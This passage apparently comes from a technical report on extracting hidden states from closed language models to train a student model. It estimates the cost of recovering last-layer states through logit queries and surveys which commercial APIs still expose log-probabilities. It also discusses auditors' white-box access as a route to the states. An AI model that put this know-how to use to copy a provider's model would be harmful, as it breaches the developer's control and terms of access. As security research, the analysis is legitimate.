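The recovered state is more compact, however. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the linear relation to compress a model's outputs without loss. For the Gemma teacher that Guigon and colleagues used, 2,560 numbers would replace about 256,000 logits. This would make Nielsen and colleagues' logit distance easier to use, since it needs every logit. But compression still requires obtaining the complete outputs first, which is easy with an open teacher.

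Collecting last-layer states from a commercial teacher would have been expensive even through the 2024 interfaces. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, after the initial work, each further complete output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 800 calls to the service. Their cost estimates imply about $5 per million calls for one-token prompts. At that price, 100,000 states, enough to fit a map from a student with 4,096 dimensions, would have cost about $400.

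Longer texts cost more because the service charges for the whole prompt on every call. Carlini and colleagues counted seven tokens of overhead per call, so a one-token prompt uses about nine tokens and a 1,000-token prompt uses about 110 times as many. With 1,000-token prompts, the same 100,000 states would cost around $45,000. Using these states as training targets for all 168 billion tokens in the longest run of Guigon and colleagues would cost about $670 million, even at the one-token price.

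### Why the middle layers stay hidden

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Researchers have recovered whole networks from their outputs, but only small ReLU networks. Carlini and colleagues argue that those methods do not scale to commercial language models, partly because the models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input and observe the effect. Commercial models also use attention and normalization, are orders of magnitude larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

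Not knowing the teacher's architecture matters for recovering its middle layers, though not its last layer. As the theory section explained, two networks with identical outputs can have middle states that no linear map relates. An engineer therefore can't expect to work out the middle states from outputs alone, however many they collect, without other knowledge, such as the type of network, that rules out the alternatives.

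### What the interfaces return in late 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments are now mostly of historical interest. For example, OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still documents log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position and an option for adjusting token scores, but support varies by model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't mention them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, don't support them either, according to an error message quoted by users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

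Google made a similar change in less time. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, and Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still lists an option to return them for up to 20 tokens. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests to two preview models, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, started to fail. When J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the answer on Google's developer forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. It is unclear whether the restriction also applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google made generally available in October 2026.

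According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the compatibility layer that lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and score adjustments. The evidence for Claude models covers only this layer.

When a service still returns 20 log-probabilities, an outsider can compute 19 differences between logits from them. Each difference is one linear equation in the hidden state, which has several thousand unknowns. The outsider can use these equations only with the matching rows of the output matrix.

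A reasoning model's state at the first word of its answer depends on all the reasoning before it, which the customer may never see. Claude's own API can return a summary of the reasoning, while the compatibility layer returns none. Without the full text, the student cannot process the same input, so its state cannot be cleanly paired with the teacher's, even if the teacher's state is visible.

Using only states from the customer's own prompt would avoid this problem. OpenAI's interface once gave log-probabilities for prompt tokens, but Carlini and colleagues report that the company has removed this option.

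### Embedding services and auditors

The embedding services that Gorbett and Jana compared also give customers vectors from closed models, but only one per text. Hidden-state training on a 1,000-token text needs 1,000 vectors from each layer it matches. The embedding may also come from a different model than the one the company sells for conversation, so aligning a student to it may teach the student little about the conversational model.

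Independent evaluators might get more access to hidden states. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines white-box access as covering logits, activations (hidden states), gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss. This would supply paired states at every layer. The paper warns that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and suggests reducing the risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers or having evaluators work on site. These precautions would protect the weights, but an evaluator who could export the activations would still have the training targets for a student.

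White-box access in this sense is a proposed standard, and defining it doesn't show that any company grants it. In most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and observe outputs but can't inspect anything in between.

None of the interface documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described above offers customers token-level hidden states. This is good evidence that hidden states are not available through those interfaces, but it can't rule out private agreements with auditors or research partners, which a public reference page would not list.

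### From open teachers to closed ones

The teachers in the previous section's student-training experiments were open models or image classifiers whose states the researchers could record. None of the experiments used the middle-layer states of a closed frontier model, so any figure for the cost of aligning a student to those states is an extrapolation.

The computation needed to fit a map can be extrapolated most safely, because it depends only on the student's and teacher's dimensions and the number of pairs. Doubling the teacher's dimension in the earlier estimate, from 8,192 to 16,384, raises the computation from about 5 trillion to 8.5 trillion multiply-adds, which still takes only seconds.

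The size of the residual is much harder to predict. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between families left much of the variance unexplained even though their open models were of similar size. Vitenko's models differed much more in size but came from one family. A closed frontier teacher would come from a different family than the student, the gap in ability would probably be larger, and the teacher would have had further training that the student's developers know little about. All of these differences could make the residual larger, though the platonic argument predicts that better models agree more closely.

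The training cost is the least certain, because experiments with teachers of a few billion parameters, such as those of Guigon and colleagues, do not show how many tokens a student would need to learn from a model many times larger.

Researchers could narrow part of this gap without any company's cooperation. One team could run a large open model and give a second team only the input text and the token-level states from an undisclosed layer. The second team would then have to find the matching layer, deal with the tokenizer and train a student, as if the teacher were closed. The results would show how much harder the task is in practice without knowing the architecture, though the best closed models may differ from the open one.

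Such a test would also miss the difficulties of working with a live service. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind its "chat-latest" name, with new versions in August, October and November 2026, so pairs collected a few weeks apart under that name may come from different teachers. Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service could return different probabilities for the same prompt, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware. A map fitted to such pairs would average over these differences, and part of its residual would come from the service rather than from differences between student and teacher.
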